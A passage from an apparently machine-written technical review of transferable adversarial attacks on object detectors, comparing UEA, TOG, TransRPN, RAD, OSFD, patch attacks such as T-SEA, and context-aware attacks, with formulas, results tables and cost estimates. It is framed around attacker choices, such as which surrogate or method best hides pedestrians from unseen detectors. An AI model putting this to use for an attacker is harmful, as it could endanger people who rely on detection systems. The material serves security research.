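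- **The surrogate and the generator.** UEA's generator trains against one particular copy of Faster R-CNN. Chow and colleagues do not say whether they trained a new generator against their own copy or reused an existing one.
- **Preparation of the images.** The later team padded photographs to keep the objects' proportions. The UEA paper doesn't describe this step, and a generator that trained on stretched photographs might do worse on padded ones.

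Nobody seems to have changed these one at a time, so the cause of the gap is unknown. For an attacker, 38% is probably the safer estimate, because it comes from people who did not design UEA and the other three victims gave similar or somewhat higher figures. At 38%, SSD300 kept 62% of its mAP under attack.

These averages also don't show which mistakes the victims made. TOG has variants that each aim for one kind of error, making objects vanish, adding objects that aren't there or giving real objects a chosen wrong label. Chow and colleagues used SSD300 to build all of these attacks for a photograph of a person and a bicycle, then tested them on SSD512. The vanishing attack also worked on SSD512, which detected nothing. One labelling attack made SSD512 report extra objects instead of wrong labels, and the other had no effect. This is only one photograph, but it illustrates that an attack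 can transfer and still cause the wrong error, which is a problem for attackers who need a specific result, such as making a pedestrian disappear.

### How much of UEA's transfer came from distortion?

Chow and colleagues attribute UEA's lead to its high distortion. UEA's largest pixel change is 0.343, which is about 87 on the 0–255 scale and eleven times TOG's. Its SSIM is 0.652, lower than the 0.81 that Wei and colleagues measured for the full objective in their preprint. The two teams may have calculated SSIM differently, or the greater weight on feature loss in the published version may have made the changes stronger.

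*Towards Generic and Controllable Attacks Against Object Detection* (2023) reports that attacks become easier as perturbations become more visible, so it compares transfer between attacks of similar visibility. The comparison of UEA with its rivals did not control for visibility.

The largest pixel change probably exaggerates the difference, because a few extreme pixels can determine it. The L2 norm is a fairer measure. Divided by the number of pixels, it was 0.191 × 10⁻³ for UEA and 0.058 × 10⁻³ for TOG on Faster R-CNN, a ratio of 3.3. Even this ratio may be too high, because dividing by the number of pixels gives smaller images a higher score for changes of the same strength. TOG scored 0.120 × 10⁻³ on the 300-pixel images of SSD300. If the testers also measured UEA at 300 pixels, its typical change was about 1.6 times as strong as TOG's.

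Other figures from the same tests make it doubtful that the amount of distortion alone explains the difference in results. By the L2 measure, TOG changed Faster R-CNN's images roughly thirty times as much as DAG did (0.058 against 0.002), yet the average relative drop on the four victims rose only from 2% to 3%. UEA's changes were at most about three times as strong as TOG's, and its average drop was 43%. If size were the only cause, a thirtyfold increase would have added about 1 percentage point to the drop, and a further increase of at most about threefold would have added about 40. That could happen if perturbations only begin to transfer above a certain size. It seems at least as likely that the pattern of UEA's perturbations helps them transfer, which may be due to the feature loss or the generator's training on many photographs.

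Small perturbations could also transfer well from a better surrogate. TOG images built on SSD300 removed 32% of the mAP of YOLOv3 with Darknet53, not far below UEA's 38%, and 51% of SSD512's, which is more than UEA removed. No pixel value in those images changed by more than 8 out of 255. With a fraction of a second of computation per image, an attacker could get much of UEA's transfer by switching to SSD300, without training a generator and with far less visible damage. UEA as published can't use SSD300 as its surrogate, because SSD300 has no region proposals.

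A test at equal budgets would show how much the distortion contributed. The quickest test would clip UEA's perturbations to 8 out of 255 and measure transfer again. This would put a generator trained without a limit at a disadvantage, so a fairer test would also train one whose output always fits the budget, as Poursaeed and colleagues did for classifiers. The testers would build UEA and TOG images on the same Faster R-CNN, at the same image size, and compare them at several budgets up to UEA's original 87. If the drop UEA causes on SSD300 shrank from 38% to TOG's 0.4%, that would mean its advantage depends on distortion, while a remaining drop of 20% or 30% would mean the advantage comes mostly from the training method.

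The test would also need a control for the effect of simply degrading the image. Nguyen and colleagues included one in their evaluation, and random noise of up to 10 out of 255 reduced detectors' mAP by 2% to 6%. Noise as strong as UEA's perturbations would presumably reduce it more. Shuffling the pixels of UEA's perturbations, as Xie and colleagues did with DAG's, would measure how much, and only the drop beyond that could be attributed to the attack.

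### Does a shared backbone explain the transfer?

Wei and colleagues had instead credited UEA's success on SSD300 to the shared VGG16 backbone. The TOG results are evidence against the idea that a shared backbone is enough for an attack to transfer. Adversarial images generated using Faster R-CNN lowered SSD300's mAP only from 76.11 to 75.80, although the two detectors share a backbone, while YOLOv3 with Darknet53 lost 5% to the same attack.

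SSD512 is a better test than SSD300, because images had to shrink from 600 to 300 pixels for SSD300, and that reduction alone had removed most of TOG's effect on Faster R-CNN. At 500 pixels, TOG's images still removed 78% of Faster R-CNN's mAP, so their effect should have survived the reduction to 512. Yet they removed only 2% of SSD512's mAP, even though the two detectors share a backbone.

Transfer was much stronger in the other direction, where images generated on SSD512 cut Faster R-CNN's mAP by 47%. A shared backbone is the same in both directions, so something else must explain the difference, perhaps how each detector uses its features or the weights it learned in training.

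TOG attacks a detector's final outputs, though, whereas Wei and colleagues had argued for attacking its features. UEA's own results test that argument better. If damage to VGG16 features were the main reason for UEA's transfer, the two SSD detectors should have lost more than the two YOLOv3 detectors. Instead, the SSD detectors lost 38% and 40%, and the YOLOv3 detectors lost 38% and 56%. The feature loss could still be useful, because different detectors may learn to respond to similar edges and textures whatever their backbone. But these figures show no sign that UEA works better on VGG16 than on other networks. That helps an attacker who doesn't know the victim's backbone.

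### UEA in later evaluations

At least one other team has rerun the comparison. *Review of adversarial examples for object detection* tested DAG, RAP, UEA and TOG on SSD300 and on a YOLO detector with a Darknet backbone. UEA again transferred best, which confirms the ranking on the same kinds of victim detector.

Later papers mostly repeat UEA's original numbers. In *Transferable Adversarial Examples for Anchor Free Object Detection*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2021) list UEA's published score on Faster R-CNN next to their own results. They leave its time blank, arguing that a fair figure would include the time spent training the GAN. They also note that nobody had reported a result for UEA on MS-COCO, a larger dataset with 80 object classes.

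*Distortion-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Bounding Boxes of Object Detectors* (Phuc, Vuong and colleagues, 2024) attacked newer detectors such as YOLOv8 and compared its results with UEA's. The UEA figures match those of 2019, except that the scores under attack are swapped, so the comparison does not seem to be a new test of UEA. Faster R-CNN's score of 5% under UEA is listed for one-stage detectors, and SSD300's score of 20% is listed for two-stage detectors. From this, Phuc and colleagues conclude that UEA is weaker against two-stage detectors, the reverse of what Wei and colleagues found.

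Nguyen and colleagues ran five attacks on MS-COCO, including TOG but not UEA. They list UEA as open-source, but they excluded methods with outdated or unmaintained code, or without clear instructions for running them, and do not say which of these problems applied to UEA. They write that UEA needs more than 30 queries and still performs worse than TOG, citing Chow and colleagues. However, Chow and colleagues give that number only for the iterations of RAP and DAG, and Nguyen and colleagues' own overview of attacks indicates that UEA makes its image in one pass.

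UEA therefore appears to have no published result on a transformer detector or on any YOLO released after version 3. The existing measurements come from detectors designed between 2015 and 2018, so they don't establish whether it would succeed or fail on newer ones. A new test would also have to account for UEA's distortion, since Nguyen and colleagues limited most attacks to changes of 10 out of 255, and UEA's largest changes were almost nine times that.

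## How do attacks transfer without a trained generator?

Newer iterative attacks give good reason to doubt that strong transfer requires a trained generator, although the generator-based UEA transferred far better than three earlier iterative attacks in tests by Chow and colleagues. Like DAG and TOG, the newer attacks follow the gradients of a ready-made detector for each new image. But most of them target something that different detectors share, such as backbone features, instead of the surrogate's final boxes and labels.

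*TransRPN* (Li, Chang and colleagues, 2021) made the most direct comparison with UEA by repeating Wei and colleagues' PASCAL VOC test with the same public code for Faster R-CNN and SSD300. TransRPN lowered SSD300's mAP from 0.68 to 0.26, close to the 0.20 that Wei and colleagues had reported for UEA. It used no generator and took at most 20 gradient steps per image. It also limited the change in any pixel value to 15 out of 255, whereas Chow and colleagues measured changes of up to 87 for UEA. On these two VGG16 detectors, an attacker can therefore get most of UEA's effect without a generator and with a much smaller maximum pixel change.

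### TransRPN attacks features instead of outputs

TransRPN was developed from RAP, an earlier attack by some of the same researchers that had hardly transferred in tests by Chow and colleagues. RAP targets the outputs of a region proposal network (RPN), whereas TransRPN targets the feature maps inside it. Li and colleagues chose the RPN because it predicts boxes directly from a feature map, much as SSD and YOLO do.

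At three layers, the attack compares the clean image's feature map f_i with the altered image's map f′_i. It then lowers their average cosine similarity:

L = (1/3) Σ_i (f_i · f′_i) / (‖f_i‖ ‖f′_i‖).

The cosine is 1 if the two maps have the same pattern, 0 if the patterns are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. The cosine depends only on the pattern, so doubling every feature value would leave it at 1.

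Each step also uses momentum, meaning that it carries over part of the direction of earlier steps:

g_{t+1} = 0.5 g_t + ∇L(x_t) / ‖∇L(x_t)‖₁

x_{t+1} = clip[x_t − sign(g_{t+1})].

Dividing by the L1 norm (the sum of the absolute values) gives every new gradient the same weight. The factor 0.5 halves the influence of older gradients at each step, so one unusual gradient does not reverse the direction in which a pixel changes. The sign function then moves each pixel value by 1, and "clip" keeps it between 0 and 255. The attack stops after 20 steps, or earlier if it has used up the budget of 15.

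Li and colleagues tested nine detectors on 1,000 MS-COCO images. The table gives mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5 for eight of them, with random noise with the same perturbation budget as a control.

| Victim and backbone | Clean | Random noise | TransRPN, VGG16 surrogate | TransRPN, ResNet-50 surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, VGG16 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
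| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-152 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| SSD, VGG16 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| SSD, ResNet-50 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.16 | 0.31 |
| SSD, MobileNet | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| YOLOv2, MobileNet | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| YOLOv3, MobileNet | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.17 |

Noise never lowered mAP by more than 0.03, so almost all of the damage came from the pattern of the perturbation. The attack also worked across backbones, but matching the victim's backbone did not always help. SSD with ResNet-50 lost 62% of its mAP to the attack built on VGG16 and only 26% to the one built on ResNet-50. VGG16 was the better surrogate against every one-stage detector. Li and colleagues suspect that ResNet's skip connections, which let signals bypass some layers, make its gradients less useful against other networks.

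The team also tested TransRPN on a Mask R-CNN from Detectron2, Facebook's detection software. On the altered images, the model found no box that matched one from the clean images. Compressing the images weakened the attack only slightly.

### RAD attacks the pixels that a detection depends on

Chen, He and colleagues (2020), in *Relevance Attack on Detectors*, compared detectors' relevance maps to find what they had in common. A relevance map scores each pixel by how much it contributed to a detection. For a photograph of a stop sign, three detectors with different designs gave similar maps, with the sign standing out. The attack, RAD, lowers the values in the surrogate's map until the objects no longer stand out. If the victim depends on the same pixels, it should miss the objects too.

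To compute the map, RAD starts from the surrogate's class outputs for the 20 most confident boxes. Let y_n be the predicted probability at output n, and T the set of m chosen outputs. Each output gets a starting relevance of

R_n = y_n(1 − y_n) if n is in T, and R_n = −(y_n/m) Σ_{t in T} y_t otherwise.

Competing outputs therefore count against the chosen ones. The program works backwards through the network and divides each unit's relevance among the units that fed into it, roughly in proportion to what each contributed. At the input layer, this gives one value per pixel and colour channel. Every operation has a gradient, so the attack can calculate how to change the image to lower the values in this map.

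Chen and colleagues also tried starting from the box-size outputs, but starting from the class outputs worked much better, leaving Faster R-CNN with an mAP of 20.5 instead of 32.5. Averaging the gradient over several copies of the image, each half as bright as the last, reduced the mAP further to 17.0.

The full attack used YOLOv3 as the surrogate, a budget of 16 and ten steps. Chen and colleagues compared it with other attacks on 5,000 COCO images. One of these, Loc, gives equal weight to errors in class and in box position.

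| Attack built on YOLOv3 | YOLOv3 (surrogate) | Faster R-CNN | Hybrid Task Cascade | EfficientDet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 33.4 | 40.7 | 46.9 | 53.9 |
| Resizing and random noise | 31.4 | 31.6 | 38.8 | 48.6 |
| Loc | 0.2 | 26.6 | 33.2 | 45.2 |
| DAG | 0.6 | 23.4 | 31.0 | 40.6 |
| RAD | 0.7 | 17.0 | 23.8 | 35.0 |

Of the three attacks, Loc was the strongest on the surrogate, YOLOv3, but the weakest on the victims. An attacker who tested only on YOLOv3 would therefore have chosen Loc.

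RAD more than halved the mAP of six of the eight victims, not all eight as the abstract says. Hybrid Task Cascade lost 49% and EfficientDet, the most accurate of the eight, lost 35%. The control, which used only resizing and noise, also accounts for some of the damage. It reduced Faster R-CNN's mAP by 22%, compared with 58% under RAD. But the control was severe, since its noise had a standard deviation of 9, while RAD's typical change was about 6.5.

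DAG removed 43% of Faster R-CNN's mAP here, although it had removed at most 3% from any victim in the tests by Chow and colleagues. Its perturbations were tiny in those tests, whereas here it had a budget of 16. The surrogate was different too, but the change fits the suspicion that some early iterative attacks transferred badly partly because they altered the images so little. RAD's results also depended heavily on the budget, and the victims' mAP fell especially steeply between budgets of 8 and 12.

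Chen and colleagues published 10,000 images made with RAD as a test set for detectors and segmentation models. Anyone can use these images to test whether the attack transfers to a new model, without running the attack themselves.

### OSFD weakens objects and strengthens their surroundings

A smaller budget can be enough if the attack makes better use of the features. Ding, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Transferable Adversarial Attacks for Object Detection Using Object-Aware Significant Feature Distortion*, limited each pixel change to 5 out of 255 but ran the attack for 200 steps. Their method, OSFD, starts from the observation that a backbone responds strongly where there is an object and hardly at all elsewhere. It maximises

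L = Σ_i (1/N_i) Σ_j [F_ij(T(x′)) − k F_ij(x)]²,

where F_ij is feature j at stage i of the backbone, N_i is the number of features at that stage, x is the clean image and x′ the altered one. The constant k is 3. T is a random transformation that rotates the image by up to 7 degrees or resizes it slightly, and then blurs it.

Suppose, for example, that a feature in the middle of a dog has a value of 10 on the clean image, so its reference value is 30. On the altered image it starts near 10, and the easiest way to move it further from 30 is to lower it, which weakens the response to the dog. Just outside the dog, the clean value and the reference are both close to 0, but a small rotation may move part of the dog's response there and produce a value of 4. Raising that value increases its distance from 0, so the attack strengthens the response around the dog. On the team's example images, the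 surrogate missed the original objects and reported many false boxes around them. The other detectors also missed the objects but did not always add the false boxes.

Ding and colleagues compared OSFD with TOG and several attacks designed for classifiers, including the Feature Disruptive Attack (FDA), which lowers features above their average and raises those below it. All the attacks had the same budget and number of steps. The attacks compared with OSFD also used momentum and random resizing. The table shows the average mAP of the seven detectors other than the surrogate. Each detector's mAP is an average over ten IoU thresholds.

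| Surrogate | Clean average | TOG | FDA | OSFD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3, Darknet-53 | 0.64 | 0.373 | 0.329 | 0.118 |
| VFNet, ResNet-50 | 0.62 | 0.215 | 0.079 | 0.042 |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-101 | 0.62 | 0.130 | 0.083 | 0.039 |
| Mask R-CNN, Swin Transformer | 0.62 | 0.123 | 0.437 | 0.054 |

With Faster R-CNN as the surrogate, OSFD reduced the victim detectors' mAP by 94% on average. The mAP of one victim, the transformer detector DETR, fell from 0.623 to 0.004.

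UEA's large lead in 2020 was over a basic version of TOG, and a better-tuned version might have closed much of the gap. When Chow and colleagues built TOG images on Faster R-CNN, YOLOv3 with Darknet-53 lost 5% of its mAP. In a later test by Ding and colleagues, the same pair of detector types produced a 67% loss with a smaller perturbation budget. Ding and colleagues used a different backbone in the surrogate, fed every detector images of the same size, and ran TOG for 200 steps with momentum and random resizing instead of ten plain steps. It isn't clear which of these changes mattered most.

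Sharing a backbone helped the attack transfer here. Perturbations built on VFNet, which has a ResNet-50 backbone, left the three other ResNet-50 detectors with an mAP of 0.005 or less. YOLOX and the Swin-based Mask R-CNN, which have other backbones, kept 0.119 and 0.088. This contrasts with TransRPN's result on SSD with ResNet-50. One possible reason is that all of these detectors came from the same public code library, MMDetection, so their ResNet-50 backbones may have started from the same ImageNet weights, which would give them more in common than two copies of an architecture with unrelated weights.

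### Why an attack overfits its surrogate

A perturbation overfits if it depends on properties of the surrogate that the victim doesn't share. Attacks on final outputs seem especially prone to this, because the output layers differ most between detectors. Li and colleagues showed this by changing only TransRPN's objective. With a VGG16 surrogate, a loss that lowers the confidence scores of proposals cut the mAP of Faster R-CNN with VGG16 to 0.02, almost as low as the feature loss did. But it cut the mAP of SSD with ResNet-50 only from 0.42 to 0.39, whereas the feature loss cut it to 0.16. Combining the two losses also transferred worse than the feature loss alone, leaving SSD at 0.27.

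More steps can make the problem worse. Suppose that raising one pixel's value blurs an edge that many detectors rely on, while lowering it exploits a quirk of the surrogate's weights. At first, blurring the edge has the larger effect on the surrogate's loss, so the attack raises the value. Once the surrogate no longer detects the object, further blurring gains little, and the quirk may come to dominate the gradient. The attack then lowers the value again, which slightly improves the attack's loss on the surrogate but restores the edge that the victim relies on.

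This explanation is plausible, but these detector experiments do not show transfer getting worse with extra steps. Li and colleagues varied the step limit from 5 to 30. The victims' mAP fell at first and levelled off at about 20 steps, because by then the perturbation had used up its budget. A proper test would continue for hundreds of steps within the budget and record the victim's mAP throughout.

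OSFD still transferred well after 200 steps, probably because of its random transformations. A perturbation that works only if every pixel lines up exactly will fail after a small rotation, so the attack has to find coarser patterns. Without the transformations, OSFD still reduced the mAP of its Faster R-CNN surrogate to 0.000, but the victims' average mAP rose from 0.039 to 0.195, and YOLOX's rose from 0.144 to 0.501. That version transferred less well than TOG, so much of OSFD's success comes from the transformations, not just the loss function.

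Yet random resizing and padding weakened TransRPN, raising the mAP of Faster R-CNN with ResNet-50 under attack from 0.02 to 0.11. The attack also became slightly weaker on the detector with the surrogate's own backbone, which suggests that it ran for too few steps rather than too many. Twenty steps may not be enough to find a pattern that survives many random changes.

### Training a patch without overfitting

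The same problem affects patches. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *T-SEA*, compared optimising a patch to training a neural network. A network that sees too few photographs memorises them and fails on new ones. A patch that "sees" only one surrogate can fail on new detectors in the same way. Attackers often respond by using several surrogates at once, but Huang and colleagues point out that suitable models are hard to find and that optimising against all of them is expensive. They instead vary the one surrogate they have, along with the photographs and the patch:

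- **The photographs.** The program slightly crops, rotates, flips and recolours each training image.
- **The surrogate.** A technique called ShakeDrop alters the network's residual blocks, which add the output of a few layers to their input. About half the time, it multiplies that output by a random number between 0 and 2. Each pass therefore uses a slightly different detector.
- **The patch.** In 90% of cases, the program covers a square of the patch with grey, so the patch can't depend on one small area.

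The team optimised each patch on 614 photographs of people from the INRIA dataset and tested it on 288 others. They treated the detector's boxes on the clean images as correct, so the clean mAP is 100. The table shows the effect of each kind of variation with YOLOv5 as the surrogate.

| Method | YOLOv5 (surrogate) | Average of seven victims |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 13.39 | 48.25 |
| Varied photographs | 18.47 | 42.42 |
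| Varied surrogate | 12.54 | 39.40 |
| Partly covered patch | 6.80 | 32.54 |
| All three | 1.37 | 19.59 |

Varying the photographs weakened the patch on the surrogate and strengthened it on the victims, as one would expect if the original patch had overfitted. The other two changes strengthened the patch on both. So an attacker can sometimes improve transfer without weakening the patch on the surrogate.

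T-SEA worked best with YOLOv2 as the surrogate, lowering the seven victims' average mAP to 9.16. AdvPatch, the earlier attack it builds on, lowered it to 36.46. Most of that improvement came before Huang and colleagues added the three kinds of variation. They first adjusted the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, and made the patch smaller during training, and these two changes alone brought the average down to 16.59. The choice of surrogate mattered even more. With the small YOLOv3-tiny, the full method only lowered the average to 47.93.

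A plain grey patch lowered the score on the same seven victim detectors to about 75 by covering part of each person. Huang and colleagues include this control, and without it a reader would credit the attack with 25 points that come from occlusion alone.

Even so, the mAP figures probably overstate how many people T-SEA hides. In Cao and colleagues' examples, a T-SEA patch reduced mAP almost to zero but hid no one completely. Their own attack, P³A, also needs only one surrogate. It lowers the product of the objectness score, the class score and the IoU with the person's original box for the most confident boxes. Lowering IoU alone failed on every image they tried, because the detector still reported a confident box. On unseen detectors, P³A completely hid at least one person in up to 52% of images.

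In the more recent *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026) also target several parts of the detector. They combine losses for confidence, box position and non-maximum suppression (NMS), the filter that deletes overlapping boxes. They report that their patch succeeds more often than earlier ones on several detectors. They say the NMS loss makes boxes more likely to delete one another, but its formula penalises overlap, and boxes that overlap less are more likely to survive the filter. The loss may help mainly because it also penalises high confidence.

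### Making the false scene plausible

The attacks described so far are designed to cause any kind of detection error. Making a detector give an object a particular wrong label is harder. Detectors use the whole image, so they may be less likely to detect a table in the sky than a table next to a chair. In *Context-Aware Transfer Attacks for Object Detection*, Cai, Xie and colleagues (2022) use this context to choose what else to change in the image.

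They count how often each pair of classes appears together in a labelled dataset, and record how far apart the objects usually are and how large. To make a detector label a bird as a table, the attack might also make it label a second bird as a chair, or report a chair where there is none. It chooses these "helper objects" at random, favouring classes that often appear with the target class. It then alters the image step by step until the surrogates, Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3, detect the planned set of objects.

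The attack starts without helpers and adds them one at a time. After each attempt, it sends the image to the victim detector and stops if the detector outputs the wrong label. This takes two to six queries, so it isn't a pure transfer attack, although it never uses the detector's outputs to adjust the perturbation.

On COCO images with a budget of 20, the attack gave the chosen object the chosen label in an average of 30.4% of cases across six victim detectors. Changing only that object succeeded in 18.6% of cases, and adding helper objects with random labels and positions raised this to 27.9%. Choosing plausible helpers therefore accounts for only about 2.5 of the 11.8 percentage points gained, and on DETR random helpers did slightly better. Part of the remaining gain may come from repeated attempts, since the attack with helpers can try several images on the victim, while the baseline seems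 to have had only one.

*GLOW* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2024) removed the queries and extended the idea to the layout of the whole scene. It searches COCO's training images for one that contains the target class and whose boxes best match those in the image under attack. It then copies the labels from that image to the matching boxes in the attacked image. The resulting combination of objects and positions has occurred in a real photograph.

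With Faster R-CNN as the surrogate, DETR as the victim and a budget of 30, GLOW succeeded in 21% to 35% of cases on COCO, depending on how closely the target label was related to the objects already in the image. The method by Cai and colleagues, used without queries, reached 18% to 34%. A crude alternative that gave every object the target label matched or beat GLOW, at 21% to 38%. Bao and colleagues designed GLOW to also give the false scene a realistic layout, which could help against a defence that checks the layout. But when success required a realistic layout too, GLOW succeeded in only 2% to 4% of cases and its rivals in 1% to 4%. GLOW beat all of them only with the target labels least related to the scene.

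These rates are much lower than one might expect from the mAP results for TransRPN or OSFD, because attacks that only disrupt a detector's output transfer far more easily than attacks that control it.

### What the attacker has to train

An attacker can use any of these methods without training a network if a suitable detector with published weights is available. The methods differ in what else they require.

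| Attack | Pretrained models | Other requirements | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransRPN | One region proposal network | None | Up to 20 steps per image |
| RAD | One detector | None | 10 steps per image |
| OSFD | One detector | Positions of the objects | 200 steps per image |
| T-SEA | One detector | 614 photographs of people | Up to 1,000 passes over the photographs, once per patch |
| Context-aware attack | Two detectors | Labelled images; 2–6 queries | Several attacks per image |
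| GLOW | One or two detectors | Labelled images | One attack per image |

TransRPN and RAD come closest to needing only public weights. For OSFD, an attacker without labels could presumably use the boxes the surrogate predicts. The context-aware attack and GLOW need labelled images, which are also public, at least for everyday objects. T-SEA does require a training run, but the resulting patch works on many images, so the attacker needs to train only once.

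An attacker may not need a detector as the surrogate. Li and colleagues compared TransRPN with DR, an attack that uses an ImageNet classifier as its surrogate. On small images, DR cut the mAP of SSD with VGG16 from 0.23 to 0.08, while TransRPN cut it to 0.04. DR was much weaker on Faster R-CNN with ResNet-50, where it cut mAP from 0.28 to 0.17 and TransRPN cut it to 0.02. DR also took 1,000 steps per image.

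### Comparisons at equal budgets

Ding and colleagues' comparison is the broadest of these at a single budget, but it leaves out UEA because, they say, TOG performs better. Cai and colleagues give the same reason for using TOG as their baseline. TOG did perform better on the surrogate itself, but Chow and colleagues had found the opposite on unseen detectors when both attacks used Faster R-CNN. So the strongest iterative attacks have beaten TOG under controlled conditions, but they seem not to have been tested that way against a GAN attack.

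Newer studies have not filled this gap. *Towards more transferable adversarial attack in black-box manner* (2025) includes a small test on 500 COCO images, with a budget of 16 and ten steps, comparing PGD, a standard iterative attack, with a version that also uses gradients from an additional ImageNet classifier. Both attacks reduced the mAP of the surrogate, a detector with a ResNet-50 backbone, from 33.51 to 0.02. On a detector with a MobileNet backbone, PGD removed 16% of the mAP and the new version removed 19%. OSFD removed far more of its victims' mAP with less than a third of this budget, but it was tested on other detectors and used 20 times as many steps.

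Two 2026 papers also suggest that transfer depends on the victim model's design. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports that perturbations can transfer between detection and segmentation models that share a backbone architecture. In *AdvSerial* (2026), patches transferred well within the YOLO family but much less well from YOLO to Faster R-CNN.

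## What must be retrained for a new dataset or detector, and what does it cost?

An attacker does not strictly have to retrain anything for a new dataset or detector. A trained generator takes in an image and outputs an altered one, which the attacker can send to any detector. The attack may work less well, though, so the attacker has to decide whether a better-matched generator is worth training. The compute and effort required depend mostly on what the attacker can download and how many settings need tuning, and the final training run can be a small part of the total.

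### Costs before the first altered image

The attacker needs training images that resemble the ones the generator will later alter. UEA's generator was trained on 5,011 photographs. Its class loss also needs the correct class of each region proposal, so someone has to label the objects, although the surrogate's predictions might be good enough. A loss based only on features needs no class labels. An attacker who moves from street photographs to thermal images has to collect a new set. If only the list of classes changes, the old images may still work, but the class loss needs new labels for them.

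Attackers often don't need to train a surrogate, because public libraries offer trained detectors for everyday objects. Iterative attacks such as TransRPN and RAD need little else, so Chan and Cheng's objection about overhead is weakest here. Chan and Cheng themselves used ready-made PyTorch detectors when they tested EvoAttack on COCO photographs. For driving images from the Waymo dataset, however, they trained the victim detector, and an attacker who wants a surrogate for an unusual kind of image may also have to train one.

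*Enhancing Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with GE-AdvGAN+* (2024) argues, by contrast, that attacks with several surrogates are hard to use in practice because the models are difficult to obtain. That may be true in specialised domains, but it is less convincing for the ImageNet classifiers in the paper's own experiments, which are all widely used.

Some attacks don't work with every downloaded model. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention* (2025) compares the overheads of several attacks that combine surrogate classifiers. One of these, CSA, needs 28 checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) from four surrogates that the attacker trains. Each surrogate took about 69.6 hours on a machine with an RTX 4090 graphics card, or 278 hours for all four, and the checkpoints took up about 22.3 GB of the card's memory. For each surrogate, the 100 training passes took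 about 20 minutes each, which was less than half of the total time. The rest was spent measuring the gap between training and validation accuracy after every pass. CSA has no generator, so long training times are not limited to GAN attacks.

Wei and colleagues do not report how long UEA's generator took to train, or on what hardware. The most detailed figures come from *Boosting Generative Adversarial Transferability with Self-supervised Vision Transformer Features* (Wu, Tan and colleagues, 2025), which concerns classifiers. Its attack, dSVA, trains a generator to make the altered image's features differ from those of the clean image. The surrogates are DINO and MAE, two public vision transformers trained on images without human labels, so the attacker trains neither a surrogate nor a discriminator.

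One pass over the 1.28 million ImageNet training images took up to 4 hours on a single RTX 4090 with one surrogate, and up to 7 hours with both. Wu and colleagues also tried surrogates that read the image in steps of 8 pixels instead of 16. These process about four times as many positions, and training took about 13 hours with one and 25 with both. Every version used over 90% of the card's memory, and the slowest could process only 6 images at a time. Two earlier generator attacks, CDA and BIA, took about as long as the 4-hour version in the same set-up.

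Training a generator can take less than a day on one consumer graphics card, but that time covers only a single run with settings already chosen.

### Tuning can cost more than training

UEA's objective has three hand-set weights, one for the similarity loss and one for the feature loss at each of two VGG16 layers. There is no reason to expect them to suit another backbone. Each feature term is an L2 norm over a whole feature map, so it grows with the number of values in the map and with their size. If a layer in another backbone has four times as many values of the same typical size, the norm doubles, and the attacker would have to halve the weight to keep the losses in the same balance. Trying every combination of three values per weight would take 27 training runs.

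The attacker also has to choose the layers. *NAT* (2025), which attacks individual neurons in a classifier, notes that even simpler generator attacks such as BIA need at least one held-out model (one not used in training) to find the best layer. The attacker can use the held-out model to check whether the images transfer, so an attacker with only one downloaded model can't choose the layers properly.

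NAT's developers trained a separate generator for each of the 512 neurons in one VGG16 layer. To save time, they first used only 3.12% of the ImageNet training images, which took 15 minutes per generator, or 128 hours in total. They then trained the best 40 generators on the full set. If training time is proportional to the number of images, each of those took about 8 hours, adding about 320 hours. An attacker who switched to another backbone would have to repeat this process, because the new backbone's neurons don't correspond to those in VGG16.

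Finding the settings for dSVA also took many runs. Wu and colleagues compared 11 layers and four kinds of internal feature for each surrogate, then varied the balance between the two surrogates in steps of 0.1. If they trained a separate generator for each setting, the comparisons took roughly 175 hours based on their reported training times, 25 times as long as the final 7-hour run. They judged the settings by how well the images fooled the victim models. A black-box attacker who can't query the victim would need to test the settings on other models instead.

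An attacker can skip most of this work by copying published settings. These work best with the surrogate they were published for, which is a good reason to keep an old surrogate even when the victim changes.

### What stops working when something changes

Once trained, the generator runs without the surrogate, the discriminator, the loss functions, class labels or region proposals. A change in the victim can therefore weaken the attack but can't stop the generator from running. At most, the attacker has to resize its output.

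Training is less flexible. UEA's training program would fail if the attacker simply replaced Faster R-CNN with a one-stage surrogate, because the class loss and the attention weights both use region proposals. A ResNet backbone would lack the two VGG16 layers used in the feature loss. A different image size would change the size of the feature maps, so they would no longer match the fixed random maps that the loss compares them with.

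The attacker can fix all of these problems. New layers and random maps are easy to set up, though the attacker has to tune the weights again. For a one-stage surrogate, the attacker could drop the class loss and the attention weights and train on the feature loss alone.

| What changes | Does the old generator still run? | What the attacker repeats to match the change |
|---|---|---|
| Image domain | Yes | Image collection, generator training, probably the surrogate and some tuning |
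| Class list | Yes | Labels, surrogate, generator training |
| Backbone | Yes | Surrogate, choice of layers, loss weights, generator training |
| Detector type | Yes | Surrogate, generator training; UEA also needs a new objective if the surrogate has no region proposals |
| Input size | Yes, after resizing | Random maps, generator training, perhaps loss weights |

Producing the altered images takes time in every row, whether or not the attacker retrains. The last column gives a maximum, because an attacker may find a suitable surrogate online or fine-tune the old generator instead of starting from scratch.

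The generator is trained to lower the average loss on its training images, so the objective doesn't control how it changes very different images. For example, it may learn from VOC photographs that a strong edge usually marks the outline of an object. A strong edge in a radar image may be something else, and the generator may put its largest changes in the wrong places. The discriminator has the same limitation because it learned what an unaltered photograph looks like only from VOC.

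A change of domain often brings a change of image resolution too. Cao and colleagues report that attackers usually train patches on low-resolution datasets such as INRIA, and that these patches tend to perform poorly on high-resolution driving scenes. An attacker can still paste such a patch onto a driving image, but it hides fewer people from the detector.

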